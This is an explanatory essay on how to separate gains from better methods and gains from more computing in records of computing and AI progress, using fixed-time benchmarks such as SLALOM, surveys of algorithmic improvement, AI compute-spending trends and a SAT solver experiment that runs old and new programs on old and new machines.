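# Measuring AI progress by the largest problem solved in a fixed time, and correcting for rising compute budgets

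## Why a record can rise without better methods

The public usually hears about progress in computing, and especially in artificial intelligence (AI), as a record or a score, such as the longest number anyone has factored or the share of exam questions that a system answers correctly. Such a figure leaves out the computing resources used to achieve it. It can rise because someone found a better method, but also because machines became faster, or because someone bought more of them or ran them for longer. Engineers who compare computers faced this problem decades ago, and some of their solutions also apply to AI.

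An invented example gives the idea. A program solves a problem of size 100 in one year, and five years later another program sets a new record at size 200. Suppose that the problem is a set of equations, that size counts the equations, and that the work grows with the cube of the size, as it does for the usual way of solving n equations in n unknowns. Size 200 then takes 2³ = 8 times as much calculation as size 100. Something has to supply that factor of eight. The candidates are the speed of each machine, the number of machines, the hours allowed and the method, and their contributions multiply:

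| What changed over the five years | Machine speed | Number of machines | Hours allowed | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster machine only | 8× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| More hours only | 1× | 1× | 8× | 1× |
| Better method only | 1× | 1× | 1× | 8× |
| Everything except the method | 2× | 2× | 2× | 1× |
| More of everything, with a worse method | 2× | 2× | 4× | 0.5× |

Every row ends at size 200. The last one is the awkward one: sixteen times the calculation should have carried the old method to about size 252, so the programmers went backwards and still set a record. (The table also assumes that two machines do twice the work of one, which real machines seldom manage.)

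In practice, progress comes from both better methods and more computing. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at fields from chess to factoring and estimated that better methods contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Where nobody had measured the methods directly, Grace suggested subtracting the hardware's share from total progress. That works only if running times stayed the same. If they grew, the result counts gains from longer runs as gains from better methods, which is a serious risk with the factoring records because people set them without any time limit.

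In AI, training runs have become longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, split the growth since 2018 in the computation used to train leading models into the same parts as the table. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of the training run 1.53×. Over five years, even without better methods, those rates compound to chips nearly 6 times as fast, 14 times as many of them, and runs 8 times as long.

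### The basic terms

*Problem size* is a number that measures how big an instance is, such as the number of equations to solve, digits in an integer to factor or disks in a puzzle. *The Design of a Scalable, Fixed-Time Computer Benchmark* (Gustafson, Rover and colleagues, 1990) says that this number should rise with the quality or complexity of the task and that a larger size must always mean more work, but that the work need not be a simple function of size.

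*Elapsed time* is the time that passes between the start and finish of a job. *Processor time*, often called CPU time, is the total time that all processors spend on the job, so eight processors working together for an hour use one hour of elapsed time and eight hours of processor time.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation done, counted in operations. In the table it is the product of the first three columns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, instead uses the word for the chips, software and infrastructure that AI needs, and notes that it can also mean the number of calculations a processor can perform per second. Neither sense works for splitting up a record, because the amount of calculation also depends on how long the machine ran.

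A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own, uses compute at two stages. Developers use *training compute* once, to produce the model. The model uses *inference compute* each time it works on a task. Models read and write text in *tokens*, units about the length of a word or part of one. People often measure inference compute in tokens because they are easy to count, but this measure is rough, since a token from a large model takes more operations than a token from a small one. A *budget* is the most time, tokens or money that a system may use on one task.

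*Algorithmic progress*, the last column of the table, is improvement in methods, so that the same result needs less compute or the same compute gives a better result. It is fairly easy to measure for a classic problem such as sorting a list. OpenAI has pointed out that it is harder to measure in machine learning, which lacks so clear a measure of task difficulty. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allows the term to include better training data as well as better programming.

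### Three ways to compare two systems

The most natural comparison fixes the problem and measures the time taken to solve it. In *COCO*, a guide to testing programs that search for the best solution to a problem, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer this comparison because it yields statements anyone can interpret, such as "seven times faster".

A fixed problem becomes too easy as computers improve. LINPACK, a standard test of scientific computers, originally timed the solution of 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which takes about 670,000 operations. A VAX-11/780, a common machine of the time, took several seconds. Gustafson and colleagues reported that by 1990 a Cray supercomputer needed less than 1/300 of a second, too short for a screen to refresh, and used less than 1/30,000 of its memory. Versions with 300 and then 1,000 equations were added, so "the LINPACK benchmark" came to mean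 several different things. If a problem is too hard, the weaker system doesn't finish, and the experimenter learns only that it needs more time than it was given.

Running time also depends on the machine, so it doesn't measure the method alone. *Benchmarking in Optimization*, a 2020 survey of good practice, warns that processor time depends on the hardware, the programming language and whatever else the processor is doing. It describes two corrections: dividing each time by the time a standard program takes on a comparable problem, or counting steps instead of seconds.

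Gustafson, Rover and colleagues preferred to fix the time and ask how large a problem each system can solve. *SLALOM* illustrates this with a race between a tricycle and a jet. The tricyclist may never finish a 100-mile race but will probably win a 100-foot one, so it is sensible to ask how far each gets in an hour. Fixing the time also matches how people use computers, since people with a faster machine mostly take on a bigger problem and wait about as long as before.

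A fixed-time measure cannot become trivial as long as the problem can grow, but it needs a sensible scale of size. In the first results for SLALOM, a test with a one-minute limit, an eight-processor Cray reached size 5,120 and a Macintosh reached size 24. The Cray did 213 times better by size and nearly 900,000 times better by operations completed, and both figures are correct. The gap between scales is even wider in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a machine twice as fast gains only one disk.

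The choice of scale can affect whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. In Grace's chess example, repeatedly doubling a program's speed makes the number of positions it examines grow exponentially, while its rating rises in a straight line.

Fixing the time controls only for hours, so a team that buys eight machines still gets credit for them. To isolate the method, one has to fix the resources and measure the score. If two systems get the same number of operations, any difference in score must come from the method, whereas giving them the same number of dollars also counts cheaper chips as progress.

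AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, seem well suited to this kind of comparison because they already produce a score. But people often quote the score without the cost, a habit that Gundlach and colleagues criticise. Scores are also hard to compare under a fixed budget. Hansen and colleagues object that if one program's error is half another's, nobody knows in general how much harder the smaller error was to reach.

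The budget may also favour one program over another. According to *Benchmarking in Optimization*, programs that guide their search with a quick-to-compute approximation of the problem tend to do best on small budgets. Evolution strategies, which improve candidate solutions through repeated random changes and selection, are more competitive on medium and large ones. Two experimenters with different budgets can therefore correctly report different winners. A program tuned for one budget may also work comparatively badly on another.

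If the budget is large enough, both programs finish every problem and get the same score. The corresponding condition in AI is *saturation*, when a benchmark no longer separates the best models, usually because they score near its ceiling.

### Why forecasts depend on the split

Forecasters need to know where an improvement came from, because its sources grow at different rates and will not all run out at the same time. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know what a system can do today.

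One reason a record can rise without better methods is that developers spend more on compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. The last two figures roughly account for the first, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at that pace, training compute would grow about 3.3-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold on the present trend.

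A developer's spending on compute can grow only as long as someone funds it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and it is growing 4× annually. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, while capital spending on AI worldwide is only now approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI points out that the top developers still have some room to grow, because other companies hold much of the world's AI compute and the leaders can take a larger share of it. After that, their growth depends much more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

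Training runs will probably stop getting longer before budgets stop growing. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and estimated that runs beyond roughly nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods. If the trend continues, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027, give or take a couple of years. They could then compensate by using more chips, but how many would depend on their budgets.

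Methods and hardware each improve at their own rate. The same analysis uses a rate of about 3× a year for methods, with a range from 2× to 6×, and 1.35× a year for hardware performance per dollar. Whether these trends would continue after spending levelled off is an important open question, since research into methods itself uses compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on this dependence. They worked with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model comes down to one line:

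growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + r × growth of research compute)

Here k measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and r measures how strongly experiment compute drives better methods. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that models will complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation gives. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

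The results depend heavily on r. The main version of the model assumes that only research compute improves methods, so the labour of researchers, human or automated, is never the constraint. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, this rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute. If labour can substitute for compute, methods would keep improving after spending stopped growing, and the delays would be shorter.

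Past data can only partly separate the effects of compute and methods, because the two rose together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this correlation as a common obstacle to attributing progress to either one, and partly avoids it by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. The two may also not be separate quantities. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from methods over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with very little compute. Some methods help mainly at large scale, and for those the last column of the invented table depends on the other columns.

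### The question for language models

For most of their history, language models improved mainly because developers made them larger and trained them on more data with more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra compute when the models are used. Reasoning systems, for instance, write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, and every step uses tokens. Each attempt at a benchmark can therefore use more compute than the attempt it is compared with.

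Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can happen because the leading models keep reaching higher scores. But these prices don't show how much of the rise in scores would remain if old and new models had worked under the same budget, or whether a benchmark that looks saturated at one budget would still separate the models at another.

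## Fixing the time and measuring the largest problem solved

The fixed-time measure grew out of a 1980s argument over whether computers with a thousand processors were worth building. Sceptics relied on Gene Amdahl's 1967 point that almost every program contains serial work, meaning steps that have to run one after another, and that extra processors do not speed up those steps.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

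Suppose that one processor needs one unit of time for a job. A fraction s of that time is serial, and N processors can share the rest, p = 1 − s. Amdahl's law gives the gain from using all N:

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

The speedup cannot exceed 1/s, where s is the serial fraction, however many processors are used. With 1,024 processors, a serial fraction of 1% limits the speedup to 91, and 4% limits it to 24.

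*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The speedups came from practical programs that calculated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 for these programs, whose serial fractions were between 0.4% and 0.8%.

Gustafson's explanation was that the formula assumes a job of fixed size, whereas users outside academic research enlarge the job to fill the time they have, for instance by making the grid finer or adding time steps. In the three Sandia programs the parallel work grew almost exactly in step with the number of processors, while program loading, input and output did not grow. So Gustafson started from the parallel run. Let it take one unit of time, of which s′ is serial and p′ is parallel. A single processor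 would need s′ + p′N for the same job, which gives

scaled speedup = s′ + p′N = N − (N − 1)s′

With N = 1,024 and s′ = 0.8%, the formula gives 1,016. It is usually called Gustafson's law, although Gustafson credited it to E. Barsis, also at Sandia.

Both laws can be right, because their serial fractions are different quantities. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson's fraction refers to the processing time on all the processors together. A serial part that fills 0.8% of the parallel run would fill only about 0.0008% of the far longer run on one processor. Using that smaller figure in Amdahl's formula again gives a speedup of 1,016. The disagreement is about which job people will want to run on the new machine.

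Gustafson's claim about users is empirical, and it doesn't hold for everyone. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that some people have problems that don't grow, so they only want a shorter running time. For example, a company with 500 employees has the same payroll to run on any computer. A fixed problem is the right test for these users. In support of the claim, Gustafson and colleagues collected descriptions of computing jobs from 1878 to 1952, and nearly all of them took minutes to hours, on technology ranging from gears to vacuum tubes. They picked the examples themselves, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits most people's experience of how long they are willing to wait.

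### The design of a one-minute benchmark

In November 1990 Gustafson and colleagues, by then at Ames Laboratory in Iowa, launched the benchmark SLALOM (Scalable, Language-independent, Ames Laboratory, One-minute Measurement). Anyone who builds a fixed-time measure has to make half a dozen decisions, and some of theirs lasted less than a year.

Gustafson and colleagues first chose a problem. It had to come in any size, resemble real scientific work and contain no hidden shortcut that only some programmers would find. They chose radiosity, a calculation from computer graphics that finds how bright each part of a wall looks once light has finished bouncing around a room. Their room is a closed box with matt coloured walls, some of which give off light. The program divides the walls into n patches and calculates how much of the view from each patch every other patch fills. It then solves n equations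 in n unknowns for red, green and blue. The 1984 paper that supplied the idea used only three grids, with 54, 150 or 294 patches. Gustafson and colleagues rewrote the calculation to accept any number of patches from six upward, because a coarse scale would hide small differences between machines.

The number of patches was also the score. The usual alternative was to count arithmetic operations per second, which can rank computers differently. In one example from the design report, computer A handles 1,392 patches in 58 seconds at 46.6 million operations per second, and computer B handles 1,400 patches in 59 seconds at 46.4 million. SLALOM ranks B higher. Gustafson and colleagues objected that operation counts tend to favor inefficient methods that keep the hardware busy.

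The limit of 60 seconds was a compromise between a realistic job and a convenient test. Any limit from about a tenth of a second to a month would have been possible. To find the largest size that fits, the program starts with one size that finishes in time and one that doesn't, then keeps testing the size halfway between them until the two are neighbours. But running time doesn't always rise with size, since some sizes suit a machine's memory better than others. The Cray and MasPar computers ran better with multiples of 64, so the experimenters searched those by hand. The same size may also finish in time on one run and miss the limit on the next. The rule was to record the largest size achieved in any number of attempts, which produces a single number but gives an advantage to whoever tries most often. For SLALOM the advantage is small, because a run that is 1% faster by luck gains about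 a third of 1% in size.

SLALOM timed everything from the moment the user pressed the Return key until the answer was ready to view. Other benchmarks timed only the heavy calculation. That made some sense for a fixed problem, because on a fast enough machine reading and writing files would take up most of the run. In a fixed minute, those tasks take only a few seconds, so the timing can include them. Setting up the equations can take much longer. In one published run of 531 patches on a Silicon Graphics workstation, it took 57% of the minute, and solving the equations took 42%.

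The rules specified what to compute but let competitors use any language, precision and algorithm. The main restriction was that the program had to work for rooms with sides from 1 to 100 units and walls that reflect between 0.1% and 99.9% of the light. Without this requirement, a competitor could have stored the answer in advance and printed it. Competitors also had to disclose special techniques, and the Ames group added improved versions to a shared library so that rankings would depend more on the computer than on the programmer's skill.

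This freedom makes it important to check the answers. For each patch, the shares of the view that the other patches fill must add up to 1, to within 0.5 × 10⁻⁸. The solution must also satisfy the equations to within a similar tolerance. The best-known results, from the Cray Y-MP, failed part of this check. *SLALOM Update*, by Gustafson, Rover and colleagues, reports that these runs used special logarithm and arctangent functions that were faster but less precise. For one set-up step, the runs passed only at a tolerance a hundred times looser than the original. The group kept them in the list with a note and promised to enforce one tolerance in future.

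### From problem size to equivalent speedup

If T(n) is the running time at size n and L is the time limit, n\* is the largest size n for which T(n) ≤ L.

For many problems the running time is roughly a·nᵏ, where a depends on the machine and the program, and k depends on the method. Setting this equal to L gives

n\* = (L/a)^(1/k)

A machine that is S times faster divides a by S, so it multiplies n\* by S^(1/k). Turned round, the same relation converts a gain in size into a speed. If n\* rises from n₁ to n₂, then

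S = (n₂/n₁)ᵏ

The *equivalent speedup* is how many times faster a machine would have to be for the old method to match the new result in the same time.

Two of the historical descriptions that Gustafson and colleagues collected happen to form such a measurement. In 1940 John Atanasoff wrote that an expert human computer needed about eight hours to solve eight equations in eight unknowns. In 1948 Franz Alt reported that a machine at Bell Telephone Laboratories, using both of its processing units, needed about eight hours for 13 equations. Both men said or assumed that the work grows as the cube of the number of equations, so the machine was (13/8)³, or about 4.3, times as fast as the expert.

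Faster machines help far less when running time grows exponentially with problem size. If the running time is a·bⁿ, then n\* = log_b(L/a), and a machine S times faster adds log_b S to the size instead of multiplying it. When b is 2, each doubling of speed adds one, as with the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In Chalmers' *Growth rates*, a chapter of a university course text, a program with a running time of 2ⁿ can solve size 13 on one computer, about 16 on a computer ten times faster, and 19 on one a hundred times faster. If the program had started at size 1,000, a tenfold speedup would still add only about three.

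Poole, in *Understanding Time Complexity*, reproduces a table on this point from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. It gives the effect on the largest problem solvable in one hour:

| Running time grows as | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | size × 100 | size × 1,000 |
| n² | size × 10 | size × 31.6 |
| n³ | size × 4.64 | size × 10 |
| n⁵ | size × 2.5 | size × 3.98 |
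| 2ⁿ | size + 6.64 | size + 9.97 |
| 3ⁿ | size + 4.19 | size + 6.29 |

(Poole's copy prints 4.46 for the first n³ entry. The cube root of 100 is 4.64.)

The Cray results allow a check of the cubic rule, because the same model ran SLALOM with one, two, four and eight processors. Eight times the computing power should double the size, and it did:

| Processors | Patches | Seconds used | Equivalent speedup if k = 3 | Equivalent speedup if k = log₂ 7 |
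|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,560 | 58.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 56.7 | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 54.81 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 59.03 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

The figures in the fourth column are somewhat too good, because these runs used Strassen multiplication, which multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When a program applies it repeatedly to larger matrices, the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.8. With that exponent, the eight processors did the work of seven, as one would expect when processors share memory and wait for each other. The check is also imprecise, because all four sizes are multiples of 64 and the four-processor run left more than five seconds unused. It supports an exponent somewhere near 3, but no more exact value.

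A longer series of runs shows how the exponent can drift. On 11 January 1991 John Gustafson ran SLALOM on an nCUBE 2 with 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 processors, and the problem sizes were 596, 994, 1,598, 2,493 and 3,720. Under the cubic rule, each quadrupling of the processors should multiply the size by 1.59, but the actual factors were 1.67, 1.61, 1.56 and 1.49. The first two are high because set-up work grows only as n² and matters most when n is small. The last two are low because the serial work that worried Amdahl remained. Gustafson and colleagues named the final stage of solving the equations and writing the answer to disk as major challenges for parallel machines.

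The mixture of costs can be written down. In the 531-patch run, set-up took about 60 million operations and the solver 135 million. Dividing the first by 531² and the second by 531³ gives

W(n) ≈ 213n² + 0.90n³

where W(n) is the number of operations at size n. This formula comes within about 1% of the published count for the Cray's 5,120 patches and within about 5% of the count for the 24 patches of a slow Macintosh. Set-up makes up roughly nine-tenths of the work at 24 patches and about one twenty-fifth at 5,120. So the same benchmark behaves like an n² problem on a small machine and like an n³ problem on a large one. When no single exponent fits, the equivalent speedup is still easy to define. It is the old method's work at the new size divided by its work at the old size, W(n₂)/W(n₁).

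The mixture can also make the rate of arithmetic grow by a larger factor than the number of processors. On an earlier nCUBE, going from one processor to four multiplied the rate by 4.16. With the larger problem, more of the minute went to the solver, where each processor did about twice as many operations per second as in the set-up. Gustafson and colleagues treated this as a real source of extra speed. It is also a good reason not to use the rate of operations to measure useful work.

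### What better methods did to SLALOM

Programmers have a saying that half of the gain in computing speed comes from hardware and half from algorithms. By that rule, if an application runs 10⁸ times faster than it did 35 years earlier, hardware and algorithms should each have contributed a factor of 10⁴. Gustafson and colleagues described SLALOM as an experiment that might test the saying over decades, and the first large result came within about a year.

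The first improvements were small. James Shearer of IBM found ways to cut the work in the set-up, which let a 25 MHz IBM workstation reach 1,347 patches. A 30 MHz model running the older program had reached 1,337. Gustafson and colleagues warned readers not to compare entries with different dates, even for identical machines.

Shearer also suggested a more radical change, which was to replace SLALOM's direct solver with an iterative one. A direct solver reaches the answer in a set number of steps, while an iterative solver starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the error is small enough. Each round takes about n² operations, so if the number of rounds stays modest, the total grows as n² instead of n³. The Ames group had deliberately allowed very reflective walls, expecting this to keep iterative solvers out, because they tend to need many rounds when light bounces many times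 before it fades. The group doubted Shearer's suggestion but invited the experiment.

In November 1991, Bjorstad and Boman published a better algorithm for SLALOM in *Benchmarking Perspectives*. It used the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, and was faster across the whole range of permitted rooms. A direct solver still needed fewer operations only below about 50 patches.

The new solver was so fast that computers ran out of memory before the minute was over. A MasPar with 8,192 processors stopped after 34.5 seconds. The Ames group therefore changed the program to divide the walls with three sets of parallel planes, which cut through the room and leave a regular grid on each wall. Many pairs of patches then have the same relative position, and the program can store one number for all pairs that share a position. This reduced storage from order n² to order n^1.5.

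That second change makes the results harder to interpret. In the original design, Gustafson and colleagues had rejected a regular division of the walls because a programmer could exploit the repeated positions, but the 1991 version allowed it. Sizes from before and after the change therefore reflect different solvers, different set-up methods and, to some degree, different problems.

The gains differed greatly between machines:

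| Machine | Old size | New size | Speedup if cost is n² | Speedup if cost is n³ | Speedup from 213n² + 0.90n³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM RS/6000 550 | 1,610 | 4,252 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 17 |
| DECStation 2100 | 377 | 1,192 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 23 |
| Macintosh IIsi with maths coprocessor | 175 | 304 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Macintosh IIsi without coprocessor | 73 | 102 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The last column is the most realistic, because the old program spent most of its operations in the solver on the IBM machine and in the set-up on the slow Macintosh. It is still an estimate, because it assumes every operation takes the same time. Gustafson and colleagues put the historical growth of computer power at more than 70% a year. At 70%, the same change of program was worth a little over five years of hardware progress on the IBM machine and about seventeen months on the slow Macintosh.

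Meanwhile, the IBM machine's arithmetic rate fell from 63.5 to 22.5 million operations per second. By the measure most buyers used at the time, it had become almost three times worse, even though it was solving a problem more than two and a half times as large.

A simplified case shows why the benefit grows with problem size. Suppose the old method needs n³ operations and the new one needs 50n², so that at size n the new method is n/50 times as fast. On a machine limited to 512 million operations, the old method reaches size 800 and the new one reaches size 3,200. The equivalent speedup is (3,200/800)³ = 64. At size 800, however, the new method is only 16 times as fast. The equivalent speedup always describes the gain at the new, larger size, so it can overstate the benefit for someone who has no use for larger problems.

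Problem size only partly explains the gains in the table, since the DECStation started with a much smaller problem than the IBM machine and gained more. This is probably because the DECStation's old result was weaker and so easier to improve on. An IBM employee had obtained the old figure of 1,610 with the company's own tuned library, while the Ames staff ran an ordinary program on the DECStation. To separate the effect of the solver from the effects of tuning and set-up, one would have to run the old and new programs side by side on each machine.

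### How often size changes the verdict

SLALOM is a single problem, whereas Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied 113 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for the same task, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They found the families in 57 textbooks and traced the improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. For a chosen problem size, they divided the number of operations an earlier method needs by the number a later one needs, and converted the ratio into a yearly rate. For hardware, they used a standard series of chip performance from 1978 to 2017.

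| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

So the answer to "have algorithms improved faster than computers?" is no for most families at all three sizes, but the share of exceptions more than doubles as the problem grows. The median family overtakes hardware only at a size of about 1.06 trillion. In one family, which covers searches for the nearest neighbour of a point, the total gain is 15-fold at size 100 and about 4 million-fold at size 100 million. (The training of neural networks has a similar dependence on scale.)

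Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one that runs in polynomial time, such as n³. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms tend to improve in large, infrequent jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. SLALOM's one large jump after a year of small improvements therefore looks fairly ordinary.

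Their measure fixes the problem size instead of the time. They considered using the growth in problem size, n_new/n_old, but decided against it because the result depends on how much computing power one assumes. The simplified example shows this dependence. With 512 million operations, the better method raises the size from 800 to 3,200, a factor of 4. With eight times as many operations, it raises the size from 1,600 to about 9,050, a factor of 5.7. But as the table above shows, fixing the size has a similar problem, because the result then depends on the size chosen. One has to choose either a size or an amount of computing power, and state the choice.

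The survey also leaves out constant factors, so 0.5n² and 50n² both count as n². This could have mattered a great deal, since the constants determine how large a problem must be before a new method is faster. Some matrix multiplication methods with excellent exponents have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no actual implementation. They therefore reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost the same improvements as before. They made this comparison for problems of size one million, so it is less reassuring for problems as small as the Macintosh's 73 patches.

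The survey also counted only improvements in the worst case. The conjugate gradient method would not count, because in the worst case it needs about n rounds of n² operations each, which is no better than n³. It succeeded on SLALOM because the rules limited the range of rooms. Real users also tend to have inputs that are easier than the worst case, so the survey probably understates what some of them gained.

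The survey covered only exact methods. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that allow a small error, and found that approximation had helped with only about a fifth of 118 problems. Problem size mattered less here, as only about 10% of the problems moved from one category of improvement to another when the size and permitted error were varied. Most gains were either negligible or enormous.

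A fixed-time test can overstate progress if it doesn't fix the required accuracy. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, but a program that may return a trip up to 1.5 times as long as the best one can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Such a test would record this as a very large increase in n\*, even though much of the increase came from making the problem easier. The Cray's rounding errors were a much smaller example of the same problem.

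### Which scale to use

*HINT* (Gustafson and Snell, 1995) lists five defects in SLALOM, two of which concern the score. The number of patches measures the accuracy of the answer only roughly, and it isn't proportional to the computer's power. Under the original cubic cost, a computer that handles 2n patches in a minute is about eight times as powerful as one that handles n. After the change of method, it is about four times as powerful. A newer method brought the cost close to n log n, so that doubling the size did mean roughly doubling the power. But by then the program had grown from 1,000 lines to about 8,000. A graduate student spent a year converting it for a parallel computer and got only twice the performance of the best workstation.

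For their next benchmark, HINT, Gustafson and Snell dropped the one-minute time limit. The computer has to find upper and lower bounds on the area under a curve, and the quality of an answer is 1 divided by the gap between the bounds. They chose the curve so that quality rises in proportion to the number of operations. The score is the improvement in quality per second, and twice the score means twice the power. This is an elegant way to compare computers, but few questions that people care about have answers whose quality rises in proportion to the number of operations.

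A more general remedy is to keep the problem and plot its size on a scale where equal speedups produce equal steps. If the computation needed grows as nᵏ, where n is the problem's size, this scale is logarithmic. When k is 3, computing power that grows by 70% a year increases the size by 19% a year if the method stays the same, and the points lie on a straight line. On a linear scale, the same points curve upward, and progress appears to be speeding up. If the computation needed grows as 2ⁿ, the right scale is linear. The same growth in computing power would add about three disks to the Tower of Hanoi every four years, which is again a straight line, but a logarithmic scale would bend it downward.

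For mixed costs like SLALOM's, one can plot the logarithm of W(n), the old method's work at size n. This works for any cost formula, as long as we know how W(n) grows with n.

In chess, the apparent pattern of growth depends on the measure used. Grace considers the number of positions a program examines, the number of levels it searches (how many moves it looks ahead), and its Elo rating, which is based on results against other players. As speed repeatedly doubles, Grace describes the growth as exponential for positions, logarithmic for levels and linear for the rating. These descriptions are less different than they sound, because the pattern also depends on the horizontal axis. Each extra level multiplies the number of positions, so search depth grows as the logarithm of speed. This is a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings, much like the rating. The number of positions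 is proportional to speed, and looks exponential only when plotted against the number of doublings.

Which of these scales to use depends on the purpose. A player who wants to beat the program cares about the rating, while an engineer who wants to know how much work the computer did cares about positions. Grace makes the same point about machine translation, where progress seemed to be slowing when measured in percentage points of accuracy. An extra percentage point probably adds far more to the usefulness of a translator that is already 90% accurate than to one that is 30% accurate. Grace advises measuring output in the same way as input when forecasting whether self-improving software would speed up.

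## Testing old and new programs on old and new machines

To separate a program's contribution from the machine's, one needs a crossed experiment. The experimenter runs an old and a new program on an old and a new machine, under one time limit, and gets four results:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | A | B |
| New program | C | D |

A and B are the old program's results on the old and new machines, and C and D are the new program's results on the same two machines. A record shows only the change from A to D. The new program contributes C − A on the old machine and D − B on the new one. These two differences usually disagree, so the split between program and machine depends on which change one counts first.

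Such an experiment compares whole programs, including their implementation as well as their algorithms. Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, distinguish the algorithm, the software that implements it and the hardware, and concede that separating all three rigorously would be impractical. A program that uses memory more efficiently therefore counts as better here, even if its algorithm is unchanged.

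### The SAT time leap challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on both old and new computers, spanning about two decades. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula "(a or b) and (not-a or b)" is true whenever b is true, but if we add "and not-b", no assignment works. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Solvers from the early 1990s assigned values step by step and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also work out which assignments caused the contradiction and add a rule that stops the search from repeating them, which is called clause learning.

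The challenge had two imaginary teams. One ran new solvers on an old machine, and the other ran old solvers on a new machine. Fichte and colleagues collected ten computers from friends and colleagues, looked for the oldest that could still run a modern operating system and modern solvers, and settled on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 with 1.5 GB of memory. The new machine was a 3 GHz server from 2019 with 128 GB of memory.

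Old solvers were harder to find than old computers. The source code of one, siege, seems to have disappeared after its author retired, although a working copy survived. BerkMin, another successful solver of the period, would not run on any recent system. The old solvers tested were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003). The new ones were MapleSat19 and CaDiCal, which came first and second in a 2019 competition, and Glucose (2016).

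The problems had to be hard enough to test a new solver but easy enough that an old one could solve some of them. Fichte and colleagues tested candidate sets with Glucose, which solved almost every problem in a set from the early 1990s in under a second. Many recent competition problems, however, were too large for the old machine. They chose an existing set of 200 problems sampled from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem.

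This choice probably favours the new solvers. One of them did the screening, and developers had often used the same 200 instances to tune their programs. Two records of SAT progress in Grace's survey show that choosing instances after the fact can have a large effect. On 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best time fell by an average of 35% in two years. The second record comes from João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who selected instances to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One of those took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The periods differ, and the hardware behind the second record is unclear, but the gap is too large for the dates alone to explain.

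The best result in each cell of the time leap challenge was:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 (Grasp) | 93 (siege) |
| Best new solver | 106 (Glucose) | 195 (MapleSat19) |

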